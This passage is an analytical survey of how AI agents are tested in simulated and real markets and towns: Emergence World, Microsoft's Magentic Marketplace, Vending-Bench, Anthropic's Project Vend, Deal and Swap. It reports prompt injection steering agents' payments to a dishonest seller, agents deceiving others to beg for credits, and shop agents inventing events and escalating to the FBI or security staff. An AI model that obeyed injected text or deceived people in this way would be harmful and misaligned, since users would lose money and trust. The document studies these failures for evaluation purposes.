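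The contest may have been better preparation for running a validator reliably. In *A Comprehensive Guide to the Chorus Validator Infrastructure*, Lutsch (2019) attributes the live network's first penalty for signing two competing blocks to a configuration error, not an attack. A reply to Dubya in *Cosmos Validator Slashing History* counted no other such penalties in the first nine months. This is a good record for about 100 validators, but nobody can tell how much the contest contributed to it.

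### The forecast of Ethereum's fee reform

Simulated participants don't always need realistic motives. In August 2021, Ethereum introduced EIP-1559, a new way of setting fees. Researchers had published a forecast of its behaviour six months earlier.

Instead of leaving users to outbid one another, the protocol now sets a base fee that every transaction must pay, and destroys the money. Users can add a tip for the miner. The reform doubled the maximum block size but aimed to keep blocks half full on average. If b is the base fee, g the amount of gas that a block uses and T the maximum, the next base fee is

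b × [1 + 0.125 × (g − T/2) ÷ (T/2)].

A full block raises the fee by 12.5 per cent and an empty one lowers it by 12.5 per cent. If the fee is 40 gwei, a full block raises it to 45, and an empty block then lowers it to about 39.4.

*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) studied this rule with mathematics and an agent-based simulation. It showed that the base fee would settle if adjustments were small but could become chaotic if they were larger. Even then, the fee would stay within a limited range, but blocks could swing between full and empty. The users it modelled were mostly simple. Each had a maximum price, stated it honestly and offered the smallest tip that miners would accept. An earlier set of simulations, described in *EIP 1559 simulations*, had also left out "smart users" who respond to the market.

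After the launch, Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues examined data from August 2021 in *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (2021). During 450 blocks of steady demand, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei while block sizes swung from empty to full, a possibility raised in the forecast. The two teams shared most of their members, so the forecasters were largely checking their own forecast, though with public data.

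The forecast described a pattern and gave no single number for how often blocks would be full. Reijsbergen and colleagues produced such numbers by simulation after the launch, but they chose the distribution of bids to fit the data, so the close match with reality is mostly calibration. The average simulated block was 51.0 per cent full, compared with 52.3 per cent in reality, and 23.2 per cent of simulated blocks were nearly full, compared with 24.4 per cent.

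Arithmetic explains why real blocks were slightly more than half full. One rise and one fall of 12.5 per cent leave the base fee about 1.6 per cent lower than before. If the fee is to stay roughly level over a long period, there must be slightly more full blocks than empty ones. For a share x of full blocks, with the rest empty, the changes cancel when

x ln(1.125) + (1 − x) ln(0.875) = 0,

which gives x = 53.13 per cent. *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (2022) derives this figure as an upper limit on average block size and checks it against more than two million blocks, up to July 2022. The averages were above 50 per cent and below the limit. This calculation came after the launch too, but it has no settings that anyone could have adjusted to fit the data.

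The forecast succeeded with such simple users because, under steady demand, the fee formula causes the swings whatever users are paying for, as long as fewer of them are willing to pay when the fee rises. *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that the reform also shortened waiting times and reduced the differences between fees in the same block, while changing the general level of fees only slightly.

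The simple model left out more when many people wanted the same thing at once. On 14 August 2021, during a sale of digital collectibles, the average price users offered jumped from 41 gwei to 1,360 within two blocks. The base fee can rise by only 12.5 per cent a block, so it would have taken 30 full blocks, or about six minutes, to rise that far. In the meantime, users competed through tips, much as they had before the reform. One miner earned 45.6 ether from a single block, compared with about 2 ether just before the rush.

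Reijsbergen and colleagues also describe a strategy that could defeat the reform. Miners who together control more than half of the computing power could keep producing empty blocks until the base fee fell to almost zero, then collect the whole price of each transaction as a tip. They were unsure whether this attack was practical. Their simulated miners fill every block from the available transactions, so the simulations could not test it.

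## How populations of AI agents are simulated before release

The miners in the simulations of Ethereum's fee reform filled every block because their programmers had given them no alternative. AI developers can avoid this limitation by putting their actual agents into the test and letting them decide what to do. Such a test emulates the agents and simulates the world around them. The third premise of the transfer argument, that simulated participants behave like the real ones, is then close to true for a developer's own agents, since the test runs the same software. It is much weaker for the other agents and people they will meet. Even an exact copy gets its opportunities, and some of its motives, from the test's artificial world.

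### Building an agent simulation

An agent's language model keeps no record of earlier calls, so the harness (the code around the model) has to supply all the information it needs each time it acts. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for agents in an artificial town. At the start of a turn, the harness gives the agent its name, profession and personality, the time and weather, the locations of the other residents, how much money it has, and how urgent its needs are on a scale from 0 to 100.

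Agents in this town have more than 120 tools, including ones for walking, voting, punching people and burning down buildings. Each agent's memory has three parts: a dated record of events, a diary the agent writes, and a list of its relationships. The harness adds some of this material to the next turn's text.

The environment is an ordinary program that stores the facts of the simulated world, such as who is where and who owns what. When an agent calls a tool, the program checks whether the action is possible, updates the facts and returns the result. An agent that tries to vote from the library fails, whatever it says, because voting works only at the town hall.

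Designers also decide how time passes. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated tourist town that updates once every simulated hour. Between updates, each of the town's 100 agents wakes and acts separately, and can perceive only what is within 80 metres.

Agents also need a way to communicate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's artificial market, where all messages go through a central server. The server offers five actions: search, send a text message, propose an order, pay, and collect new messages. Suppose a customer wants empanadas and free parking. The customer's agent searches for restaurants and asks a few of them about parking. A restaurant's agent replies with a proposal that lists the items and the price, and the customer's agent pays. Restaurants can't search for customers,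 so even a restaurant with a good agent sells nothing unless a customer's agent finds it.

Finally, the program keeps a log. Akkil and colleagues recorded every action, message, memory entry and vote, which let them compare what agents said with what they had done. In one town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when it had some. They used a language model to find suspicious statements, and the log also let them catch that model's mistakes. In another town, the model flagged 28 statements as deceptive. The log confirmed that 12 were deceptive and showed that 7 were not. The other 9 could not be checked.

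Regmi and colleagues used their log to track the money in their simulation. In all 91 runs, the total matched the sum of the agents' balances at every recorded hour. This rules out many bookkeeping errors, but it doesn't show that the simulated economy behaves like a real one.

### Which participants a developer can copy

A developer's copies of its own agents can still differ from the originals in memory. Test agents usually start with no memory, while an agent that has worked for someone for three months makes every decision with that history. Regmi and colleagues found no detectable change in their town's economy when they removed the agents' memory, but they compared only six pairs of two-week runs, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

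Copying another firm's agent is harder. A developer may be able to rent the same model, but it won't have the other firm's private instructions, which can greatly affect how the agent behaves. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes a rebuilt version of the Emergence World town in which all ten agents ran on the same Grok model. In two of its experiments, the agent with one particular character profile committed 90 and 86 per cent of the crimes, so knowing the model alone would not have been enough to predict which agent would commit most of them.

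A test can't include model versions that don't exist yet, and old versions become unavailable. By November 2026, xAI had retired the Grok model used in the original town, so the researchers who rebuilt the town had to use a newer model. They also had to write their own program for the town because the original wasn't public.

Human users are the hardest to simulate, and designers usually replace them with something much simpler. Bansal and colleagues gave each simulated customer a fixed list of items it wanted and had a language model turn the list into a request, so the customers never changed their minds.

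Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who put factual questions to competing AI systems. Each user's preferences depended only on whether earlier answers had been correct. In the second half of the simulation, the system Qwen3 received 58 per cent of the questions if it had been present from the start, but 36 per cent if it had joined halfway through. An early start probably helps real companies too, but the advantage in this simulation follows largely from the rule that users return to whatever has worked for them, and its size is weak evidence about people who also care about price or follow a friend's advice. A live pilot such as Project Deal has real users but exposes them to the agents' mistakes.

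### Buying and selling in an artificial market

Bansal and colleagues built markets of two sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and another with 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in some experiments and building contractors in others. The researchers ran each experiment five times and measured how well the agents served their customers. A purchase at price P was worth

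U = V × F − P

to the customer. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, V is $40. Paying $18 at a restaurant with free parking is then worth $22 to a customer who needs parking, while the same meal at a restaurant without it is worth −$18.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total the market allowed. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches, and one small model, Qwen3-14b, often stopped before paying or bought things without comparing them.

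The paper's summary says that performance "degrades sharply with scale", but the evidence comes mainly from an experiment that varied the number of search results, not the size of the market. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. A developer can conclude that these agents did worse with long lists, but not that a market with more buyers and sellers would work badly.

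The researchers also tested whether dishonest businesses could mislead the agents. They edited a business's description to include fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about its rivals. They also tried prompt injection, which is text that poses as an instruction to the agent reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

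All the models read the same descriptions, so the differences between them are an observed result. But the researchers devised the tactics, not the selling agents, so the test has a closed strategy set, like a simulator of liquidators. Resisting these tactics doesn't show that an agent would resist one devised by a real fraudster.

Every model chose the first offer it received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and worry that businesses would compete on speed instead of quality. The agents weren't told to hurry, so the preference came from the models themselves. How much harm it does depends on the market's rules and on how much the offers differ. An agent in this market can pay as soon as one offer arrives, but the server could hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, which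 would remove most of the reward for speed. The researchers used three identical businesses to test whether agents favoured the top of a list, and if the offers in this test were identical too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one.

### Crime in five artificial towns

In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues compared five towns of ten agents over 15 days. The towns had the same map, rules and characters. In four of them, all the agents ran on a single model, with a different model for each town, and the fifth town used a mixture of the four. The crime counts below come from *Emergence World*, a summary by Emergence AI, the company that built the platform.

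| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 |

The instructions encouraged some of this. They told agents that they needed "Influence" and could gain it by writing good blog posts or getting proposals accepted, but also by punching or intimidating others, though they also said that violence was a crime. They told the character Anchor to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations as one way to do so. The town had a police station, but nothing happened to agents who were reported. These choices help explain why there was violence at all, but not why the Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and the Claude agents none, because both groups had the same instructions.

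According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, the Grok agents appear from the logs to have died because they ran out of energy, which falls constantly and which agents must pay to restore. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, mentions Grok's crimes and its extinction together, which makes it sound as if the agents killed one another. The GPT-5-mini agents also died out, though they committed almost no crime.

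The mixed town seemed to show that agents change their behaviour to fit their neighbours. This table gives crimes as a share of each model's actions:

| Model | Alone | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI concluded that Claude agents, peaceful on their own, had picked up coercive habits from the other agents. The evidence for this is thin. The two Claude agents took 8,168 actions, of which three were crimes. One agent, Kade, committed all three, and they could easily have been part of a single quarrel.

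Grok's tenfold drop is more impressive, but the Grok agents had different roles in the mixed town as well as different neighbours. In the Grok town, a Grok agent played Anchor. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent played Anchor, and the three Grok agents played a scientist, a designer and an intelligence specialist. Anchor committed most of the crimes when researchers rebuilt the town with a newer Grok model, so losing that role may explain part of Grok's drop. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Kade also broke the rules in 3.6 per cent of its actions when it ran on Grok. A fairer test would compare the same three characters in both towns.

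It is also unclear how many times each town was run. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each one several times and that the general pattern held, but they report only one representative run of each. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes the study as having only one run per model. Either way, the published figures don't show how much the results varied between runs.

### Wages and prices in a tourist town

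Regmi and colleagues modelled their town on Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 places and 3,981 menu items. The agents worked shifts, bought food and in some cases owned businesses. The researchers compared towns where a tourist arrived every two hours on average with towns where six arrived every hour. They ran each main condition nine times for two simulated weeks, but excluded one low-tourism run because too few visitors had arrived.

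| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any trade | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

Revenue rose because more businesses had customers and each of those businesses sold more. Multiplying the two growth ratios gives almost exactly the total increase. Hardly any of the extra money reached the workers, as wages fell from 90 per cent of revenue to 20 per cent. Owners changed almost none of the menu prices.

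Owners could have changed their prices, so their failure to do so is a real observation. But agents set prices in only about 18 of some 28,000 tool calls, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus were partly rigid by design. They suggest reminding owners that they could raise wages when a shift fills up. Their conclusion would be wrong if the reminder alone made wages respond, but they didn't test this.

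The platform's limit on the number of conversations may have mattered too. About 97 per cent of invitations to talk also failed, so workers had little opportunity to ask for a raise. Two weeks is also a short time, and many human café owners would keep the same menu and wages through a busy fortnight.

In nine runs, the researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 of the 100 agents, chosen at random. Thirteen days later, those agents still had 96.7 per cent of the money. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3 or 4 per cent of it, while human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. This result is stronger than the one on wages because the recipients were chosen at random and lived in the same town at the same time as the agents who got nothing. It still depends on what the agents could buy there.

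Longer runs changed one conclusion. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96, so a developer who stopped there would have reported that rich agents stay rich. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, though the 12-week figure comes from four runs and the 26-week figure from only one.

### Correlated decisions in a financial market

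Central banks worry that AI agents could destabilize markets even if none of them misbehaves. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that similar agents might all respond to a shock in the same way at the same moment and turn a small fall in prices into a crash (The Next Web, 2026). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is preparing to study this risk in simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Its *Project Logos* (2026) will compare language-model agents acting as portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules.

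A little arithmetic shows why correlation matters. Suppose each of n managers makes trades that vary with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two managers is ρ. The variance of their average trade is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n.

If 100 managers trade independently, ρ is zero and the average trade has a standard deviation of 0.1σ, because most purchases and sales cancel out. If ρ is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.55σ. The market as a whole then swings more than five times as widely, even though each manager's trades vary no more than before.

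The design could easily create some of this correlation, because managers who receive the same news and instructions will often make similar trades, whatever model they run on. The rule-based managers provide a comparison, but if their rules vary widely, the AI managers will look alike by contrast. Changing the mix of models while keeping the news and instructions fixed would show how much of the correlation comes from the shared model.

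BIS plans to study what causes correlated behaviour and how to reduce it, but it has announced only the project's design and aims, with no results or number of runs. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* summarises other simulations, in which language-model agents were less coordinated but also less predictable than some agents that had learned to trade by trial and error.

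### Why one run is not enough

An agent simulation can turn out differently each time, even with the same agents and rules. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a small difference on the first morning can lead to a feud by the evening. Write the result of a run as m + e, where m is the model's general tendency and e is the effect of chance. If a researcher runs models A and B once each, the difference between the results is

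(m_A − m_B) + (e_A − e_B).

The researcher sees only the sum. One run of each model doesn't show how large e usually is, so the researcher can't tell how much of the difference would remain if both models ran again.

Three runs of the rebuilt town in *Guardrails Between Agents* had identical rules but produced 0, 4 and 33 crimes, which shows how large e can be. In a later experiment, the researchers compared two systems for handling crime reports by running each five times and counting the crimes. Under one system, a report might or might not lead to a conviction, while under the other, every accurate report did.

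| Run | Conviction uncertain | Conviction certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 123 |
| 2 | 68 | 89 |
| 3 | 46 | 13 |
| 4 | 67 | 33 |
| 5 | 65 | 2 |
| Total | 267 | 260 |

Over all five pairs, certain conviction made practically no difference to how common crime was. But with certain conviction, crime was nearly six times as common in the first pair and almost absent in the fifth, so a researcher who had run only one of those two pairs would have reported a large effect.

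Repeating a test makes the average more reliable, but only slowly. The standard error, which is the typical error in the average, is s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of runs. In the runs where conviction was certain, the average is 52 crimes and s is about 52, so the standard error after five runs is 23. Reducing it to 5 would take about 108 runs, and detecting failures that happen once in thousands of runs would take far more.

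Adding more agents to a single run is no substitute for more runs, because agents in the same town react to one another. One theft can lead to twenty acts of revenge. The formula for portfolio managers also applies here, so a hundred agents whose behaviour is highly correlated provide little more information than one.

Regmi and colleagues learned more from a small number of runs by pairing them. They gave two versions of the town the same seed, the number that determines the program's own random choices, and changed only one thing between them. If the change had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and the chance of nine pairs all differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.4 per cent.

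When the researchers replaced their usual model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b, all eight measures they compared moved consistently, including the typical agent's wealth, which fell by 23 per cent. Part of this may come from the harness, since gpt-oss-20b needed different technical settings and still produced some unusable output. With six pairs, as in the memory test, even perfect agreement would occur by chance 3.1 per cent of the time.

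Some differences are so large that a few runs are enough to establish them. If Claude's town had almost no crime in every run and Gemini's had hundreds of crimes, three or four runs of each would be convincing. Publishing the crime count for every run would show whether the difference was that consistent.

### Changing the rules and the wording

An obvious objection to all of these studies is that the designers found what they had put in. A fight is unsurprising, for example, when agents have a tool for punching and one of them has been told to stir up conflict. The objection is especially strong for *Guardrails Between Agents*, which tested three levels of reward for crime and chose the lowest that produced at least ten crimes a day. That choice largely determined the amount of crime in its later runs. The study also adjusted its town until it resembled the original Grok town, so the resemblance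 can't count as independent confirmation.

The best reply is to change the scenario and see which results still hold. The same researchers reran some of their towns without the effects of Influence, so that agents no longer gained by hurting others. Crime fell in three of the six pairs of runs and rose in the other three, so this reward doesn't seem to have been the main cause.

They also changed a rule that had allowed agents to report crimes only at the police station. Once agents could report from anywhere, they reported crimes much more often. Anchor still committed most of the crimes, and punishment still didn't stop it, so those findings don't depend on the old rule. But certain conviction now came with less crime than uncertain conviction, 118 offences against 154, and did better in four of the five pairs. The old rule may have hidden a real effect, but even if certainty made no difference,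 it would do better in at least four of five pairs 19 per cent of the time by chance.

Another problem with this experiment is that the researchers told one group of agents that a reported crime "may be proven" and the other that it "is always proven". The second group may have behaved better because of the convictions or merely because of that sentence. Running the same system with each sentence would separate the two effects, though one group would then have false information.

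The most useful profile to rewrite would be Anchor's. The rebuilt town copied its profiles almost word for word from the original, so nobody has shown how much crime would remain if Anchor were an ordinary mediator. The profile alone isn't enough to cause a lot of crime. In the original mixed town, where Anchor ran on Gemini, it committed only three crimes, while two other Gemini agents with milder profiles committed 216. Researchers therefore need to vary the model and the wording together, because the same sentence can affect one model much more than another.

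By this standard, the other studies are only partly tested. The preference for first offers in Microsoft's market appeared with both restaurants and contractors, so it doesn't depend on the product, but it may still depend on how the server delivers offers. When Regmi and colleagues moved the agents to different places in their simulated town, six of eight measures didn't detectably change. They compared two models on wealth and tool use but not on wages or prices, so the flat wages may be peculiar to one model.

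A developer with five hundred holiday-booking assistants could write three versions of their instructions and three versions of the hotel market's rules, then run each of the nine combinations five times. A two-day run with ten agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* had a spending limit of at most $14. If costs rise in proportion to the number of agents, the developer's 45 runs would cost a manageable sum of about $31,500.

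If the assistants drive up room prices in all nine combinations, the designers' choice of words probably isn't the cause. If the assistants book unneeded rooms only when their instructions tell them to act quickly, the developer can remove that instruction before release and run the test again.

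## AI agents in simulation compared with agents in real use

By running the test again, that developer could learn whether the instruction causes unneeded bookings in the simulation, but not whether the assistants behave the same way with real hotels and customers. That requires comparing simulated results with real ones, which very few people have done. The closest comparisons are Anthropic's Project Deal and Project Swap, which ran agents in a real market and in copies of it. Both used Anthropic's own employees. Other studies compare a simulated business with a different real one, or simulated customers with sales records.

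The third premise is that simulated participants behave like real ones. These cases support it more strongly for a developer's own agents than for other participants. Some mistakes that agents make in simulation also occur in real use. Simulated customers are a much poorer guide to real customers, who want and say things that the designers didn't anticipate.

### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson run Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), they put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find wholesalers with a search engine, order stock by email, set prices, and direct a second agent that did the physical work, such as filling the machine.

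The simulation has no individual customers and calculates sales with a formula. For each product, OpenAI's model GPT-4o supplies a normal price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. For example, if cola normally costs $2 a can and sells eight cans a day, with an elasticity of 1.5, an agent that charges $2.50 is 25 per cent above the normal price, so sales fall by 37.5 per cent, to five cans a day. The program then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products on offer, and adds random noise.

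The simulated wholesalers are more lifelike than the customers, with whom an agent can't converse. When an agent writes to a real company's address, GPT-4o composes a reply using information about that company from the web.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and measured the value of its cash and stock at the end.

| | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
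| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One human player | $844 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money, but only three of its five runs made a profit. In the shortest run, about 18 simulated days long, it treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI. The human figure comes from one person who played for five hours, so it is only a rough benchmark.

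### A real shop in San Francisco

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a real shop to run in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, played the wholesalers. The suppliers were therefore artificial in both tests, and the largest difference was that the shop had real customers.

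Claudius's customers could do more than choose whether to buy. They asked for discounts, and Claudius handed out many discount codes and gave some items away. One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, which led others to ask for metal objects too, and Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. Another customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

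A real shop's surroundings also affect its sales. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept the price when a customer pointed this out. Vending-Bench's formula does not account for free drinks nearby, so it would have calculated sales from GPT-4o's estimate of a can's usual price.

The shop lost money, and its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. A developer who had seen only the simulated average would have expected a healthy profit. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the shop used a later model, sold a much wider range of goods, and was only a single run.

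Another kind of failure did appear in simulation before it occurred in the shop. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. This resembles the simulated run involving the FBI, in which a false belief about deliveries also led the model to imagine an emergency. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode in the shop, but in both cases a Claude model lost track of the facts during a long job. A simulator can reproduce that kind of failure without realistic customers.

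### The later phase of the shop

The losses of early 2025 no longer describe even this shop. By December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The shop had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and had expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had a customer database and a web browser, and could always see what each item had cost. Its new instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes.

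Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic concluded that it shared many of the same weaknesses.

Customers kept finding new weaknesses in the agents. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Someone else persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on the manager's name. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had become head of the business.

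The models, tools and instructions all changed between the two phases, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had not improved.

Testing with new customers provides a partial check. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the setups from both phases in their newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. The shop's results therefore depended heavily on its customers, and a simulator with only one kind of customer can't show how much the results vary.

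### Customers built from sales records

Real sales records are a better basis for simulated demand than a language model's estimates of how many cans people buy. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with six months of orders from 99 real vending machines, covering 220,128 items. Its agents run 20 simulated machines in factories, offices, housing blocks and other sites for 180 days. Stock takes three days to reach a shared warehouse, and every visit to a machine costs money.

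To check the simulated customers, the researchers set the data-based inputs using only records from before an eight-week test period. They then filled simulated copies of 67 machines with the products that the real ones had held during those eight weeks. Total simulated sales came within 0.7 per cent of the real figure. This overstates the simulator's accuracy, because the model takes each machine's usual level of sales from its earlier records, and errors on different machines can cancel out. For individual machines and weeks, the errors added up to 47 per cent of sales. That was still better than assuming each machine would repeat its average from the previous four weeks, which gave errors of 56 per cent.

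This is validation in the strict sense, and few agent simulations have any. But the researchers ran it with all products at their normal prices. They chose the elasticities themselves, between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the site, and write that the response to price remains unvalidated by design. An agent in AutoVend sets prices, so its score depends partly on numbers that nobody has checked. For a product that makes up a small part of the shelf, the most profitable price is

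cost × ε ÷ (ε − 1),

where ε is the elasticity. A drink that costs 2 yuan should therefore sell for about 3.43 yuan if ε is 2.4 but for 2.80 if it is 3.5. An agent that learned the right price in the simulator could easily charge the wrong one in a real factory canteen.

AutoVend also gives more recent evidence of what agents can do. It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and four of them earned less than a simple program with fixed restocking rules. Running 20 machines from one warehouse is much harder than running one, so this result doesn't mean that agents have become worse since 2025. The customers still can't ask for a discount, so even a high score would be weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a newsroom.

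### Four markets, one of them real

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each interview became the instructions for that person's agent. The agents then traded for a week on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and belongings. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In runs B and C, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

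Only run A of the four was real. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. They learned which run was real only after answering a survey about all four.

The runs differed so little that the design can separate some effects that Project Vend mixed together. Runs A and D had the same model, people and instructions, so any difference between them is due to chance. Two such runs give only a very rough estimate of how much a market varies, but most agent studies have no estimate at all.

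The mixed runs measure the effect of a better model. Many people had Opus in one and Haiku in the other, so comparing each person's results across both controls for some people owning more desirable things. Opus users completed about two more deals each. When the same item sold in both runs, it sold for $3.64 more on average if Opus was the seller. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. These price differences are substantial because the median price was $12.

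Much of a stronger agent's advantage comes at the other party's expense. Anthropic estimates that sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more for an item and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, sellers couldn't all get more while buyers all paid less. A developer who tests a new agent against old ones will therefore tend to overestimate how much it will help users once everyone has it.

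The finding that people didn't notice a weaker agent is less certain than the finding about prices. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. Fairness ratings were almost identical for the two models, which is better evidence that the disadvantage was hard to notice.

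Project Deal can't show whether stakes change behaviour, even though it had one real market and three unreal ones. Each person gave one interview, before any trading, and had the same reason to take it seriously for every run. Whether a run was real only made a difference after trading ended, so comparing run A with run D shows how two equally serious markets differ by chance. To measure the effect of stakes, Anthropic would have had to tell half the participants, or half the agents, that no goods would change hands. The experiment also didn't address whether an agent works out for itself that it is in a test.

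The participants were selling their own belongings, such as snowboards, so they had a stake in the trades that a contest with test tokens lacks. Organisers who follow Vernon Smith's method must pay people to care about worthless objects. But the participants were also colleagues, and one told Claude that it was important to seem nice and not to haggle. Anthropic notes that it hadn't made the market especially competitive or adversarial. Trading with dishonest strangers would have been a harder test.

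### What the agents didn't know about their users

One participant in Project Deal found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and nobody had told the agent that he had one. *Project Swap*, a more controlled experiment, measured how much this kind of missing information matters.

For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. Each chatted briefly with Claude about their reading and then sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared these rankings with the agents' guesses.

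Ten books make 45 pairs, and for each pair the researchers could check whether the agent ranked the same book higher as its user did. The agents agreed with their users on 61 per cent of pairs. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so after the chat the agents matched their users on about five more pairs out of 45 than they would have by guessing. Subtracting the share of disagreements from the share of agreements gives a score of 0.22, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect match. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, and it probably is, but an agent choosing between two of the books would still pick the wrong one about two times in five.

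Some of those errors matter little. A person may hardly care which of two books comes fifth and which sixth, but that pair has the same weight in the 61 per cent figure as a pair with one book by a favourite author and one the person would never open. Weighting each pair by how much the person cared about the difference would show more clearly how much enjoyment people lost through the agents' errors.

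According to Anthropic, the agents traded well once trading began, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users. Simulations like Microsoft's artificial market, where each simulated customer had a complete list of what it wanted, don't test for this problem. They measure how well an agent shops when it has a clear request, so they will overestimate its performance in real use if the main problem there is that people leave things out.

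Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. This is consistent with the results of Project Deal, where people who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't get significantly better prices after allowing for their higher asking prices.

The re-runs are a useful supplement to a live pilot. The real exchange happened only once in each office, and the re-runs show how else it might have gone. But they can't supply information that people never gave in their chats. Every re-run uses the same chats, so if a user never mentioned having already read a novel, fifty re-runs will repeat the resulting mistake. Adding up the agents' gains over many runs can therefore produce a very precise estimate that is still consistently too high or too low.

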